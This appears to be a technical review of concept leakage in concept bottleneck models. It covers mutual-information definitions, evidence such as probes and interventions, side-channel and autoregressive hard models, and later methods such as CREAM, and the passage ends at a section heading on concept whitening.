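# Methods for blocking concept leakage in concept bottleneck models

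## How concept bottleneck models leak, and what would count as stopping it

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts a list of human-named concepts from an input and then predicts a label from those concepts. Given a photograph of a bird, a CBM first estimates each attribute on a fixed list, such as whether the wings are black or the belly has stripes. It then predicts the species from those estimates alone. Researchers had built such models for faces and animals by 2009. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave them their present name and showed how to make one from an ordinary deep network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss term that ties each unit to its concept.

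The network consists of a concept predictor, g, which maps an input x to one value per concept, and a label predictor, f, which maps those values to the label, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). Because the label predictor sees only the concept values, people treat them as an explanation, for example that the model predicted "crow" because it found black wings and a heavy beak. Leakage is information that a concept's value carries beyond what the true value of that concept conveys. When the label predictor uses such information, the explanation fails because the prediction depends on something the concept names don't describe.

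The concept predictor first gives "black wings" a raw score, which can be any number. A sigmoid function often converts this score into a probability between 0 and 1. A model that passes the score or the probability to the label predictor uses soft concepts, and a model that passes only 0 or 1 uses hard concepts. In either case, a person can overwrite a concept's value at test time, and the label predictor then uses the new value. This is called an intervention. For example, a birder who sees that the model has mistaken a shadow for a black wing can set that concept to 0, which may change the predicted species. Raw scores have no natural values for "absent" and "present", so Koh and colleagues used the 5th percentile of the scores seen in training for "absent" and the 95th for "present".

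Their bird photographs come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB), which many later studies of leakage also use. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each labelled with 312 yes/no attributes. A single crowdworker, not a bird expert, supplied each annotation, and one worker could call a belly red when another would call it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues cleaned the attributes by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species have after the vote. They acknowledged that males, females and young birds of one species can differ, and that a photograph may hide the part in question. Because the vote gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, a concept predictor can do well on CUB by recognising the species and reproducing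 its labels, even for parts that the photograph does not show.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training. Independent training fits the concept predictor and the label predictor separately, using the true concepts for both. Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, then trains the label predictor on the concept predictor's outputs. Joint training fits both together, minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. On CUB, the joint model with λ = 0.01 got the species wrong in 19.9% of test photographs, compared with 24.0% for independent training and 24.3% for sequential training. An ordinary network without concept supervision got 17.5% wrong. The average concept error was about 3% for all three CBMs, so the joint model's better labels did not come from noticeably better concepts.

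### How the extra information gets in

The usual training loss does not prevent leakage. Its concept term trains each concept's unit to take a value that reveals the true concept, but does not limit what else that value encodes. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a unit could even encode the entire input and still satisfy this loss.

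*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains the mechanism with a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so the true concepts cannot separate them. Under joint training, however, the concept predictor can learn to output a slightly higher probability for "fur" than for "tail" when the image shows a cat, and the reverse when it shows a dog. The label predictor then identifies the animal by comparing the two probabilities. A person reading the explanation sees "fur: yes, tail: yes" in both cases and cannot tell why the model predicted cat or dog.

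An example with invented figures shows why training favours such a code. If the concept predictor outputs 0.99 for both concepts, lowering one of them to 0.97 adds about 0.02 to the concept loss (in natural logarithms). A label predictor that can only guess between cat and dog has a label loss of about 0.69, and the code brings that close to zero. The code therefore lowers the total loss even when the two losses are weighted equally, and a λ of 0.01 makes the added concept loss count a hundred times less.

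The same code undermines interventions. When someone confirms that the animal has fur and sets the probability to 1, the correction is right, but it erases the small difference the label predictor relied on, so accuracy can fall.

Joint training lets the label loss shape the concept values directly, but leakage also occurs in sequential training, where the concept predictor is finished before any labels are used. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to classify digits as odd or even, with equal numbers of each. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and held-out images. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so a label predictor given the true concepts could only guess,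 with 50% accuracy. A label predictor trained on the frozen concept predictor's probabilities reached 69% accuracy.

Later descriptions of this test vary. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives the digits as 3 and 4. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) gives them as 4 and 5, but describes a model that is trained on those two digits and then given all the others. The difference matters because in the original set-up the true concepts never vary and so convey no information, which means the whole gain over guessing must be leakage. Lockhart and colleagues also ran their own version of the test with a nearest-neighbour classifier as the label predictor, which scored 67.3% on soft concepts and 50.5% on hard ones.

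According to Mahinpei and colleagues, the effect arises because the probability that a network assigns to "is a 4" depends on how far the image lies from the network's decision boundary for that concept. That distance carries information about the image even when the image is clearly not a 4. In their experiment, the direction along which the images vary most had a correlation of −0.72 with the values for "is a 4" and −0.67 with the values for "is a 5". Position along that direction alone can predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. Lockhart and colleagues reproduced the effect with four clusters of points in a plane, arranged so that the true concept gives no information about the label. Soft concepts still gave 85.6% label accuracy, while hard concepts gave 49.5%.

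The amount of this kind of leakage depends on engineering choices unrelated to the concepts. On another synthetic problem from Mahinpei and colleagues, the true concepts allowed 74.5% label accuracy. Accuracy was 95.9% with raw scores from a sequentially trained concept predictor, and 89.5% when those scores were first passed through a sigmoid. High label accuracy in a soft CBM is therefore poor evidence that the concepts are relevant to the task.

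### Leakage in terms of mutual information

Information theory makes the definition exact. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about a variable Y in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. The mutual information I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B) is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other, and it is zero only when the two are independent. The conditional mutual information I(A; B | C) is the same reduction when C is already known.

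Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ for the value that the model gives it, and Y for the label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the conditions for two kinds of leakage:

- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The model's value for a concept tells more about the label than the true concept does.
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The model's value for one concept tells more about another concept than the first concept's true value does.

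The right-hand sides account for the part of this information that is legitimate, and only the excess counts as leakage. For example, black wings narrow down the species and make a black tail more likely.

These conditions apply to one concept at a time. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead take all the concepts together and define leakage as I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C), which is the information the model's concept values add about the label once every true concept is known. The two definitions can disagree. Suppose the value for "black wings" also encodes whether the beak is hooked, and "hooked beak" is itself on the list. The wing value then carries more information about the species than wing colour does, which is task leakage under the single-concept condition. The joint quantity is zero, because the true concepts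 already include the beak. The single-concept condition can also miss a leak, because a badly learned concept loses some legitimate information, and that loss can cancel out the extra information it has gained.

A concept set is complete if it holds all the information in the input about the label, or I(Y; X | C) = 0, where X is the input, Y the label and C the whole set of true concepts. The best label predictor has an average loss of H(Y | C) when given only the true concepts, and H(Y | X, C) when also given the input. The difference is I(Y; X | C). So the information missing from an incomplete set equals the most a model can reduce its label loss by passing that information through its concept values.

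Mahinpei and colleagues measured the gain in a toy test. They generated data with three independent yes/no concepts, each true half the time, and labeled a case positive if at least two were true. They then left out the third concept. The two remaining concepts determine the label when they agree, but when they disagree, as they do half the time, the label depends on the missing concept and can only be guessed. The true concepts therefore allow at most 75% accuracy and leave half a bit of uncertainty about the label. A network trained on the two true concepts reached 75% accuracy and an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.875. A jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts in soft form had an AUC of 0.999. Either of its two concept values alone predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would be guessing.

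Some leakage remained even when the concept list was complete. When Mahinpei and colleagues put the third concept back on the list, each concept value still predicted the other two concepts with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67, although the concepts were independent in the data. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) note in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that if several values carry information about the same concept, a model can still predict the label correctly when one of them is wrong.

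Incomplete concept lists are hard to avoid in practice. Parisini and colleagues imagine a CBM that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept on the list covers. If the model learns to encode signs of spread in the value for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also unknowingly changes the information about spread that the label predictor receives.

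The definition also excludes information conveyed by a concept's true value, even if the concept is meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of digit images and used "which side of this plane" as meaningless concepts. A hundred of them, in hard form, predicted odd or even with 78% accuracy on a four-digit subset. By the definition used here, this is legitimate information in badly chosen concepts, because the true side of a plane does convey something about the image. The researchers instead took the result as a sign that hard concepts can leak as well. Soft values raised the accuracy to 92%, and that increase does fit the definition of leakage.

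### Removed, relocated or withheld

A method that claims to stop leakage can remove, relocate, or withhold the surplus information. If the method removes it, the concept values no longer contain it and it reaches the label predictor by no other path. If the method relocates it, the concept values look cleaner, but the label predictor still receives it elsewhere, usually through a side channel made of extra units without concept names that connect the input to the label predictor. If the method withholds it, the concept predictor's raw scores still contain it, but a later step, such as rounding the scores to 0 or 1, keeps it from the label predictor.

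After relocation, the prediction still depends partly on information outside the concept list, so Espinosa Zarlenga counts side channels as a route for leakage. With withholding, the prediction does depend on the listed concepts, but the leak returns for anyone who reads the raw scores as degrees of "black wings" or trains a new label predictor on them.

Several kinds of evidence help to tell these outcomes apart. One is label accuracy, compared with the most that the true concepts allow. Another comes from probes, small separate classifiers that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's internal values. Interventions supply the rest, and they can use true or deliberately false concept values. With an incomplete concept set, one would expect roughly this:

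| | Label accuracy | Probes | True values written in | False value written in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Within what the true concepts allow | Find no surplus | Matches a label predictor trained on true concepts | Label responds as that predictor's would |
| Relocated to a side channel | Can exceed it | Find the surplus in the side channel | Can exceed that predictor | Label may barely move |
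| Withheld | Within what the true concepts allow | Find the surplus in the raw scores | Matches that predictor | Label responds as that predictor's would |

Accuracy above the limit shows that surplus information reached the label predictor, as in the toy test, but accuracy below it does not rule out a leak, because ordinary concept errors lower accuracy and can hide one. The limit must also be low enough for a leaking model to exceed. Havasi and colleagues treat the 112 voted attributes of CUB as a complete set, and high label accuracy with a complete set does not suggest leakage. Researchers therefore often withhold some of the attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga keeps 22 attributes, and Almudévar and colleagues keep 12 of 27 attribute groups.

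On the full list of CUB concepts, another possible sign of leakage is a model that predicts species far more accurately than it predicts the concepts. Havasi and colleagues trained a joint model with λ at 0.01 that got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1% of test photographs but still named the species correctly in 82.1%. Some gap is normal, because a model can tolerate some concept errors and still identify the species. Their independently trained soft model got every concept right in 48.1% of photographs and the species in 72.8%. Such tolerance is much less likely to explain the joint model's wider gap.

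High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft CBMs on synthetic images of coloured shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both predicted concepts and labels with 100% accuracy. They then replaced every predicted concept value with the true one. The first model matched the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the second fell 67 percentage points short of it.

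Parisini and colleagues regard a poor response to true concept values as a sure sign of leakage, but they don't treat a good response as proof that there is none. A poor response can also occur without leakage. On knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that interventions helped less when the label predictor was linear, even under independent training, where the label predictor is trained without any leaked signal. To account for this, Parisini and colleagues compare each model with a label predictor of the same design trained on the true concepts.

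Only probes can distinguish removal from withholding, because the label predictor behaves the same way in both cases. Almudévar and colleagues give a clear example of withholding. On Shapes3D, a set of synthetic images in which the label was the object's shape, they left the floor and wall colours off the concept list. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those colours the raw scores removed beyond what the true concepts removed. The raw scores removed 18.1% in an ordinary CBM and 18.4% in an autoregressive one, which predicts its concepts one after another and passes them on in hard form. Label accuracy was 100% for the ordinary CBM and 29.7% for the autoregressive one. The raw scores held about as much extra information in both models, but the autoregressive model did not pass it to the label predictor.

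A probe has to take the true concepts into account, as theirs did, or ordinary correlations between attributes will look like leakage. It can also miss information that is there. Such estimates are also rough. Makonnen and colleagues, for example, sometimes obtained negative leakage, although true mutual information can't be negative.

False values matter most when a model has a side channel. Koh and colleagues warned that nobody can cleanly intervene on a single concept in such a model, because the side channel may carry the same concept. Suppose the side channel has picked up the wing colour from the photograph. If a birder enters the true colour, the concept value and the side channel agree, and the predicted label is correct whichever of them the label predictor relies on. If she enters a false colour, they conflict, and the predicted label shows which one the predictor relies on more.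 The test is weaker on CUB, because majority voting leaves at most 200 combinations of attributes in the training labels, one per species, so changing a single value to a false one will often create a combination that matches no species. No label is then correct, and the fair comparison is with the output of a label predictor trained only on true concepts and given the same combination.

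## A side channel and autoregressive hard concepts

Hard CBMs pass only 0s and 1s to the label predictor, so it cannot use extra information encoded in the concept probabilities, but they usually predict labels less accurately than soft CBMs. Havasi and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy without returning to soft concepts. They start from a hard CBM whose concept predictor and label predictor are trained separately on the true concepts. For a new input, the model draws 200 sets of 0/1 values from the concept predictor's probabilities, gives each set to the label predictor and averages the resulting predictions.

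Havasi and colleagues blame the lost accuracy on two things. The concept list may be incomplete, so that no combination of 0s and 1s conveys what is missing. The concept predictor also treats the concepts as independent given the input, so it cannot express that an animal has fur or scales but not both. Soft CBMs can make up for both shortcomings by leaking. Havasi and colleagues instead add a side channel to address the incomplete list, and use an autoregressive concept predictor, which predicts each concept in turn based on the earlier ones as well as the input, to address the independence problem.

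### Unnamed binary units

The side channel consists of L extra units, called z. Each is 0 or 1, like a hard concept, but has no name or annotations. The label predictor receives both the concepts c and the units z. In the example where "fur" and "tail" cannot separate cats from dogs, one extra unit that is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs is enough to separate them.

Training maximises the sum of two terms over the training examples:

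log p(c | x) + log E[p(y | c, z)], with z drawn from p(z | x)

The first term rewards the model for predicting the true concepts c from the input x. The second rewards it for predicting the label y from the true concepts and the sampled z, and y is the only training signal for z.

The sampling step creates a difficulty. Training a network requires knowing how a small change in its weights changes the loss, and a unit that jumps between 0 and 1 gives no such slope. Havasi and colleagues use the REINFORCE estimator, which rests on the identity

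∇E[p(y | c, z)] = E[p(y | c, z) · ∇log p(z | x)]

The right-hand side needs only the slope of the probabilities, which is smooth. The training program draws several values of z and makes each one more likely in proportion to the probability that the label predictor assigns to the true label given that value. Suppose the label predictor gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a cat photograph when the unit is 1 and 0.3 when it is 0. The push towards 1 is three times as strong, so the unit gradually settles on 1 for cats. The estimator is unbiased, and Havasi and colleagues say it works well when z has few units.

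A user can switch the side channel on or off at prediction time. When it is off, the model averages over the values that z typically takes for inputs with the same concepts, p(z | c). Setting z to zero instead would not work, because the label predictor was trained on informative values of z. Computing the average directly would require going through the whole training set for every prediction, so Havasi and colleagues train a small network with one hidden layer, the amortization network, to estimate z from c. With the side channel off, the model samples c from the input and then z from c, so z adds no information about the input beyond what c contains.

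### A score for how complete the concepts are

The same machinery gives an estimate of how much the concept list is missing. The completeness score is

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

or the information that the true concepts carry about the label, divided by the information that the concepts and the input carry together. It runs from 0, when the concepts reveal nothing about the label, to 1, when the input adds nothing to them.

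In the earlier toy problem, the label depends on three concepts but only two are on the list. Those two remove half of the label's one bit of uncertainty. If the input reveals the third concept, the listed concepts and the input together remove the whole bit, so C = 0.5/1 = 0.5. If the input reveals nothing about the third concept, it removes no more uncertainty, so C = 0.5/0.5 = 1, even though the listed concepts still allow only 75% accuracy. A score of 1 therefore means that the input adds nothing to the listed concepts, but does not mean that those concepts determine the label.

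Havasi and colleagues estimate C as a ratio. The numerator is the entropy of the label minus the model's average label loss with the side channel off, and the denominator is the same difference with the side channel on. For example, the entropy for 200 equally common species is 5.3 (in natural logarithms). If the loss is 1.5 with the side channel off and 0.5 with it on (both invented figures), C is 3.8/4.8, or about 0.79. The estimate depends on how well the side channel has trained. If it has learned nothing, the two losses are equal and C is 1, no matter how much the concept list leaves out.

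### Predicting concepts one after another

An ordinary concept predictor that is uncertain whether an animal has fur or scales may give each a probability of 0.5. Sampling the two concepts independently then gives the animal both in a quarter of draws and neither in another quarter. These combinations never appear in the label predictor's training data.

The autoregressive predictor estimates concept k from the input and all earlier concepts, p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁). It first draws "fur", again with probability 0.5. It might then give "scales" a probability of 0.02 if it drew fur and 0.98 if it did not. Impossible combinations now appear in 2% of draws. Each concept has its own small two-layer network, which receives the earlier concepts and the features the main network extracts from the input.

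When a user intervenes to correct a concept, the correction should also affect concepts that come earlier in the order. Suppose a user sets "scales" to 1. The model has already sampled "fur" without using this correction, so half of its 200 samples have both. Havasi and colleagues fix this with importance weighting. They weight each sample by the probability the model assigns to the corrected value, given that sample's earlier concepts. The 100 samples with fur get a weight of 0.02 each and the 100 without fur get 0.98, which reduces the weighted share of furry animals from 50% to 2%. With several corrections, the weights multiply. Interventions remained effective in a test that reversed the concept order.

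### Results with the full concept lists

Havasi and colleagues tested the models on CUB and on predicting an early warning score (EWS) from MIMIC-III hospital records. The score runs from 0 to 15 and rises as a patient's vital signs become more abnormal. The EWS data cover 17,289 patients at 796,250 points in time, with 13 input features and 22 concepts such as "mild fever" (one point) and "severe hypotension" (three points). MIMIC-III has no concept annotations, so the researchers generated them from the vital signs. They blurred the boundaries between severity levels to imitate unrecorded differences between patients, so even an ideal model would get some concepts wrong.

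They treat both concept lists as complete, so any remaining gap should come from the concept predictor. The results below are percentages. Concept accuracy is the share of test cases in which every concept is right. A model that got each of CUB's 112 concepts right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would score only about 32%.

| Model | EWS concepts | EWS label | CUB concepts | CUB label |
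|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7 | 47.6 | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

On the medical task, the autoregressive model has the best concept and label accuracy. On CUB, its label accuracy is one percentage point below the best soft model's, but its concept accuracy is far higher.

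Leakage cannot account for all of the difference on CUB. The independent soft model and the plain hard model train their concept predictors in the same way, on the true concepts and without labels. As expected, they score the same on the medical task, but they differ by 20 points on CUB. One likely reason is that the hard model trained for 150 epochs (passes through the data) and the soft ones for 60. The soft models also had a linear label predictor on CUB, while the hard models had a two-layer network. The gain from 68.0% to 81.4% between the two hard models is a fairer measure of what autoregression contributes.

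The majority vote on CUB probably helps the autoregressive model too, because a predictor that conditions on its earlier outputs can more easily predict a set of attributes that all match one species. The model's concept and label accuracies are nearly equal (81.4% and 81.7%), which is consistent with this explanation.

Havasi and colleagues intervened on the models by correcting one group of related concepts after another. On both datasets, this made the sequential and joint soft models worse at predicting the label, and they still made mistakes even after every concept had been corrected. The independent soft model and both hard models improved, and the autoregressive hard model did best.

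A later comparison was less favourable on label accuracy. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) retrained the autoregressive model on CUB with a different image network, which they froze before training the concept layers. Its label accuracy was 67.0%, against 73.8% for an ordinary soft CBM, although its concept accuracy was the highest of the models they compared. It also took 14 times as long to train as the ordinary CBM. Havasi and colleagues had also reported slower training on CUB, with about 4.6 hours for the autoregressive model and about 53 minutes in total for the soft models.

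### Results with shortened concept lists

Havasi and colleagues tested the side channel by leaving concept groups out of training. The medical concepts form five groups, one for each vital sign, and each CUB group contains related attributes, such as all the wing colours. They used 20 side-channel units for the medical task and 100 for CUB, after finding that more units brought no significant gain. All these models used the autoregressive concept predictor.

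The hard model matched the label accuracy of a jointly trained soft CBM on the same shortened lists when the side channel was on, and that of a hard model that had never had a side channel when it was off. The completeness score rose towards 1 as the researchers added groups. On CUB, it reached 1 while the label accuracy obtained from the true concepts was still rising. The researchers attribute this to attributes that are not visible in the photograph. Knowing a bird's belly colour can help identify the species, for example, but the input doesn't contain that information if the belly is hidden.

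Interventions still worked in these tests, despite Koh and colleagues' warning about side channels. On the medical task, models trained with a side channel and only some of the concept groups responded to corrections exactly as the model trained on all the concepts did. On CUB, corrections helped less when models were trained on only one or two groups, but the difference soon disappeared as groups were added. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) cites their paper for the view that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and the ability to intervene. The claim about intervention contradicts these results.

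The corrections may have worked because of the training objective. The label predictor learns from the true concepts, whereas z contains only what the network extracts from the input, so the concepts are usually more reliable for anything they cover. This advantage is especially large in the medical task, where the blurred severity levels give the true concepts information that no function of the vital signs can reproduce, so a side channel could hardly replace them.

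### What the side channel contains

Havasi and colleagues conclude that the side channel models precisely the information missing from the concepts, "the information that is leaked in the soft joint model". This is relocation in the terms used here, because information that a soft CBM would leak through the value for "fur" now travels through units that aren't presented as fur. That is a real gain for anyone reading the concept values, though Havasi and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are only partial while the side channel is on. Their closing statement that the modified models "no longer suffer from leakage" holds for the concept values, but not for the whole prediction while the side channel is on.

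The evidence for "precisely" is weaker. It consists of two matching accuracies, one with the side channel on and one with it off, and both would match whether or not z repeats the listed concepts. For example, one model's side channel could carry only what distinguishes species with identical listed concepts, while another's carries a complete code for the species. Both models would identify the bird with the side channel on, and with it off, both would replace z with values typical of the listed concepts and be left with the same uncertainty. The soft model used for comparison also had λ = 1, and a soft model with λ = 0.1 was seven points more accurate on the full CUB list. Matching the λ = 1 model therefore does not show that the side channel holds everything a soft model can leak.

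The loss does not favour the economical code over the complete one, because the label term rewards z for helping to predict the label and does not penalise it for repeating the concepts. Capacity does not rule out the complete code either, since eight binary units can distinguish 256 classes and the CUB models had 100 units. On CUB, a code for the species would also reveal every voted attribute, because the species determines them. Later researchers measured how far side channels duplicate concepts, and the next section covers methods for preventing this duplication.

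The completeness score does not detect when the side channel duplicates information in the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes a model with a complete concept list, one side-channel unit and a linear label predictor whose weights are all zero except the one on that unit. Every prediction comes from the side channel, yet C is 1, because z can be estimated from the concepts and the label loss is the same with the side channel on or off. C measures how much information the side channel adds, not how heavily the label predictor relies on it.

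Switching z off guarantees that the label predictor receives only the sampled 0/1 concepts, without any extra information that the concept predictor's raw scores may contain about the input. The guarantee does not hold when z is on. If a hospital leaves z on for better accuracy and shows doctors the concepts as the reason for a prediction, that explanation may be incomplete, but the hospital can check whether the prediction changes when z is off.

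The off mode also obscures part of the reasoning, because the concepts still influence the label through the amortization network and the unnamed units. Debot and Marra object that this puts a neural network between the concepts and the label even when the label predictor is linear. They propose replacing z with a constant value, so that the label predictor's weights show how the concepts lead to the label.

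### Earlier models with unsupervised concepts

Side channels were originally meant to raise accuracy, not to prevent leakage. In *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, Sawada and Nakamura (2022) added unnamed units to a soft CBM to make it more accurate when few concept labels are available. The units' design comes from self-explaining neural networks, which learn concepts without annotations. These networks predict the label as a weighted sum of concept values, and a second network computes the weights for each input. Sawada and Nakamura's loss adds two terms to the usual label and concept losses. One trains a discriminator to tell whether a set of unnamed values belongs to a given image, which pushes those values to carry information about the image. The other keeps the weights stable under small changes.

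On CUB, their model misclassified 17.7% of birds, against 19.9% for a CBM trained the same way. Of its 256 units, 112 were named. With only 16 unnamed units, the error was 18.3%, so a small side channel gave most of the improvement. On BDD-OIA, a set of driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions, the average F1 score for the actions (a measure that combines missed and false detections) rose from 0.610 to 0.658. The input-dependent weights are a second route around the named concepts, and Debot and Marra count them as part of the side channel.

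Sawada and Nakamura checked for duplication indirectly. They replaced randomly chosen named concepts with unnamed units, then found the unit that correlated best with each of the original 112 attributes. The average of these correlations fell about as much as it did in a CBM that lost the same concepts without replacement. They infer that named and unnamed concepts had little correlation. The check shows that no single unnamed unit took over a removed concept, but it cannot detect an unnamed unit that repeats a concept still on the list, because the named unit would then be the best match. It also cannot detect a concept that several units encode jointly.

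### Restricting which concepts can affect which labels

Kalampalikis and colleagues limit the paths through the whole model. In their Concept REAsoning Model (CREAM), the user draws a graph of which concepts may influence one another and which may influence each class. Fixed masks in the network set every other connection to zero. In their graph for clothing, "clothes" leads to "tops", and "tops" leads to the classes T-shirt, pullover and shirt. For mutually exclusive concepts, a softmax makes the values sum to 1. The concepts stay soft, and they train the whole model jointly.

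The side channel is optional and has one number for each class, which can affect only that class. Training drops the entire side channel with a set probability, often 0.8 or 0.9, so the label predictor has to use the concepts alone most of the time. An intervention changes the concepts but not the side channel.

Kalampalikis and colleagues measure leakage as the amount by which a model's label accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts, or zero if there is no excess. They apply it to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes, with eight concepts. The concepts identify four of the classes. The other six fall into two groups of three, tops and shoes, and within each group a predictor can only guess. With equal numbers of images in each class, the best possible accuracy from the true concepts is (4 + 1 + 1)/10, or 60%.

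An ordinary soft CBM reached 91.2%, an excess of 31 points. CREAM without its side channel reached 57.1%, with no excess. To find the cause, the researchers removed the restrictions one at a time. When they restricted links among concepts but let every concept affect every class, the model reached 90.3%. Adding the softmax lowered accuracy to 67.6%, with large variation between runs. Once they restricted the links from concepts to classes, accuracy stayed near 57% whatever else they changed.

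The researchers describe CREAM as, to their knowledge, the first leakage-free soft CBM framework. The result is good evidence that sparse links can stop a leak that an ordinary CBM exploits heavily, but it covers only one dataset and one measure. Accuracy was three points below the limit, so concept errors could be hiding a small leak, and the researchers did not probe the concept values for extra information. The masks also do not strictly prevent the model from encoding class information in a concept's value. The model could still use small differences in the value of "tops" to distinguish three classes that all depend on it, although it did not learn to do so in this experiment.

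The protection also depends on a graph with few links. For CUB, Kalampalikis and colleagues let all 112 concepts affect all 200 species, so the graph lacks the restriction that worked on clothing. Their measure also could not reveal a leak there, because the full list of concepts allows 100% accuracy.

With the side channel on, CREAM reached 92.4% on the same clothing task, close to the 92.7% of a network without concepts. The extra 35 points come from information outside the concept list. The side channel's outputs hardly varied for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify, but varied strongly for T-shirts and shirts, which the concepts don't identify. This is more direct evidence than two matching accuracies that the concepts and the side channel handle different distinctions.

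To measure how much the model relies on the concepts, the researchers calculate how much adding the concepts reduces the prediction loss, both when the model has no other input and when it already has the side channel, and average the two reductions. They do the same for the side channel. The concepts' share of the total is called the concept channel importance, and the researchers recommend keeping it above 0.5. It was 0.80 in the clothing test and 0.96 on CUB. A model with a high share can still depend heavily on the side channel. When the researchers shuffled the side channel's values among the clothing images, accuracy fell by 35 points. The measure also does not show whether the two channels carry the same information. If each could predict the label perfectly by itself, each would have a share of 0.5.

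Higher dropout raised this share and made interventions more effective. On CUB, CREAM's accuracy stayed almost the same with up to 55% of the concepts removed. With dropout at 0.8, the concepts' share stayed above one half even when only about a tenth of them were left, whereas with dropout at 0.1 it fell below one half once about 40% were removed. Dropout changes how much the label predictor uses the side channel but does not remove the information in it.

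### Penalising reliance and updating the side channel

Debot and Marra directly penalise reliance on the side channel. They compare a model's normal prediction with the one it makes when the side channel has the same value for every input. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the two predicted labels agree. A penalty in the training loss reduces the difference between the two predictions. They tested several designs on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and on the task of adding two handwritten digits.

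Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even where the concepts sufficed for the task and the label predictor was flexible enough to use them. The penalty can have little effect on accuracy. A linear model that predicted whether a face looks young was 84.75% accurate with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also moved the largest weights from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. In the same study, dropout of the kind CREAM uses also raised the score, but by less.

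The digit task shows that a side channel can make up for the limits of a linear label predictor, even when the concept list is complete. A linear predictor cannot compute some functions of the concepts, such as whether exactly one of two is true, unless the side channel supplies combinations like "the first but not the second". With linear predictors, models trained with the penalty could be highly accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both.

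Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, measure a similar quantity in language models with a concept layer before the output. The layer has channels for known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder. As they increased training compute, a larger share of the prediction went through the concepts. Their largest model, Steerling-8B, still has unnamed channels despite drawing on a library of more than 33,000 concepts.

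Another weakness of the older designs is that correcting a concept leaves the side channel unchanged. If a birder corrects the wing colour, z may still carry the wrong one. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) model the raw scores of the concepts and the side channel as one joint Gaussian, with covariances that the network predicts for each input. Changing a concept's score then shifts the expected scores of the side-channel units that covary with it. For example, if a concept and a unit each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, raising the concept's score by 4 raises the unit's expected score by 2. The model then samples 0/1 values from the updated scores.

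An additional loss term trains the label predictor on the true concepts together with the updated side channel. On a dataset of animal photographs, the model reached 91.8% accuracy before any corrections, using only 9 of the dataset's 85 concepts. A linear classifier given the true values of those nine concepts reached 76.2%, and a plain hard CBM reached 68.2%. The side channel carries information beyond the nine concepts, as its designers intend.

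The extra loss term mattered most when the side channel was large. On CUB with 22 concepts, a model with 20 side-channel units responded to corrections with or without the term. With 500 units, correcting more concepts barely changed label accuracy in the model trained without the term but greatly improved it in the model trained with the term. Marcou and colleagues point out that the Gaussian update may hardly change the side channel after a correction, even when the side channel holds related information. This happens when concepts and unnamed units vary together across inputs but the network predicts only a small covariance between them for each input.

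## Decorrelation among concepts and between concepts and a side channel

One concept's value can carry information about another concept, and a side channel can repeat information that the concepts already hold. Researchers have tried to prevent both kinds of overlap by removing statistical relationships between units during training. The earliest attempts dealt only with the named concepts.

### Concept whitening

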